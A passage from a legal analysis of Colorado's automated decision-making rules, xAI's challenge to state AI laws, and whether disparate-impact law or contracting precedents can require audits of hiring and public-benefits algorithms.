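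The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says the office must adopt rules before January 1, 2027. The office published a draft in August and a revised one on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the October 26 hearing, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply. The office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. If the office adopts the rules on time, xAI's deadline will fall in January at the latest.

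The equal protection claims will be much weaker against the new law, which does not tell companies to prevent disparities, so the court may never decide whether preventing disparate impact compels discrimination. Objections to compelled disclosure may survive, though xAI has had little success with them so far. A federal judge refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and Jenner & Block reported in the spring that the company's appeal was pending. The discrimination argument has still had political effects. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after its repeal.

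### The two footings compared

| | Contracting cases | Disparate-impact law |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the audit | A government wants to use race in a remedy | An institution fears a lawsuit, or a rule requires the audit |
| What a finding permits | A racial remedy, if the evidence of discrimination is strong enough | A better model or practice, normally without using race in decisions |
| Whom it binds | Governments, and only if they choose to use race | Public and private employers and housing providers, and others where a statute or local rule says so |
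| Exposure to constitutional attack | High, since every racial remedy faces strict scrutiny | Lower today, but the theory in the Colorado suit threatens the liability itself |

Unlike the contracting cases, disparate-impact law gives an institution a reason to audit even if it has no interest in helping minority applicants. It also requires less proof. In the hiring example, the employer needs to know that model 2 works as well as model 1 and rejects fewer Black applicants, but not whether its own managers, earlier employers or the schools caused the disparity.

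The drawback of basing audit duties on disparate-impact law is a weaker correction. If the best race-blind model still leaves a large gap, as it might with the computer science courses in Ho and Xiang's example, the search ends and the employer may lawfully keep the model. To go further, a public employer would need the kind of evidence *Croson* requires, and even then the ban on adjusting employment test scores by race might prevent it.

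A public agency's search could also become riskier if the Supreme Court sides with the parents in the Montgomery County case, because white applicants could then challenge a switch from model 1 to model 2 as racially motivated. The agency's best defense would be records showing that it wanted a valid test with fewer unnecessary barriers, as Title VII requires.

Neither legal basis applies to some agencies, such as the benefits office whose new software would wrongly reject 300 more Black applicants than white applicants each year. The office has no past discrimination that would justify a racial correction. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act do not cover its decisions about benefits, and the federal department that funds it may no longer enforce a disparate-impact rule. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about public benefits, but it places the duties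 of a user on "a person doing business in Colorado", which fits a contractor running the software better than the office itself. The office can test the software and choose a better model, but little in federal law would require it to.
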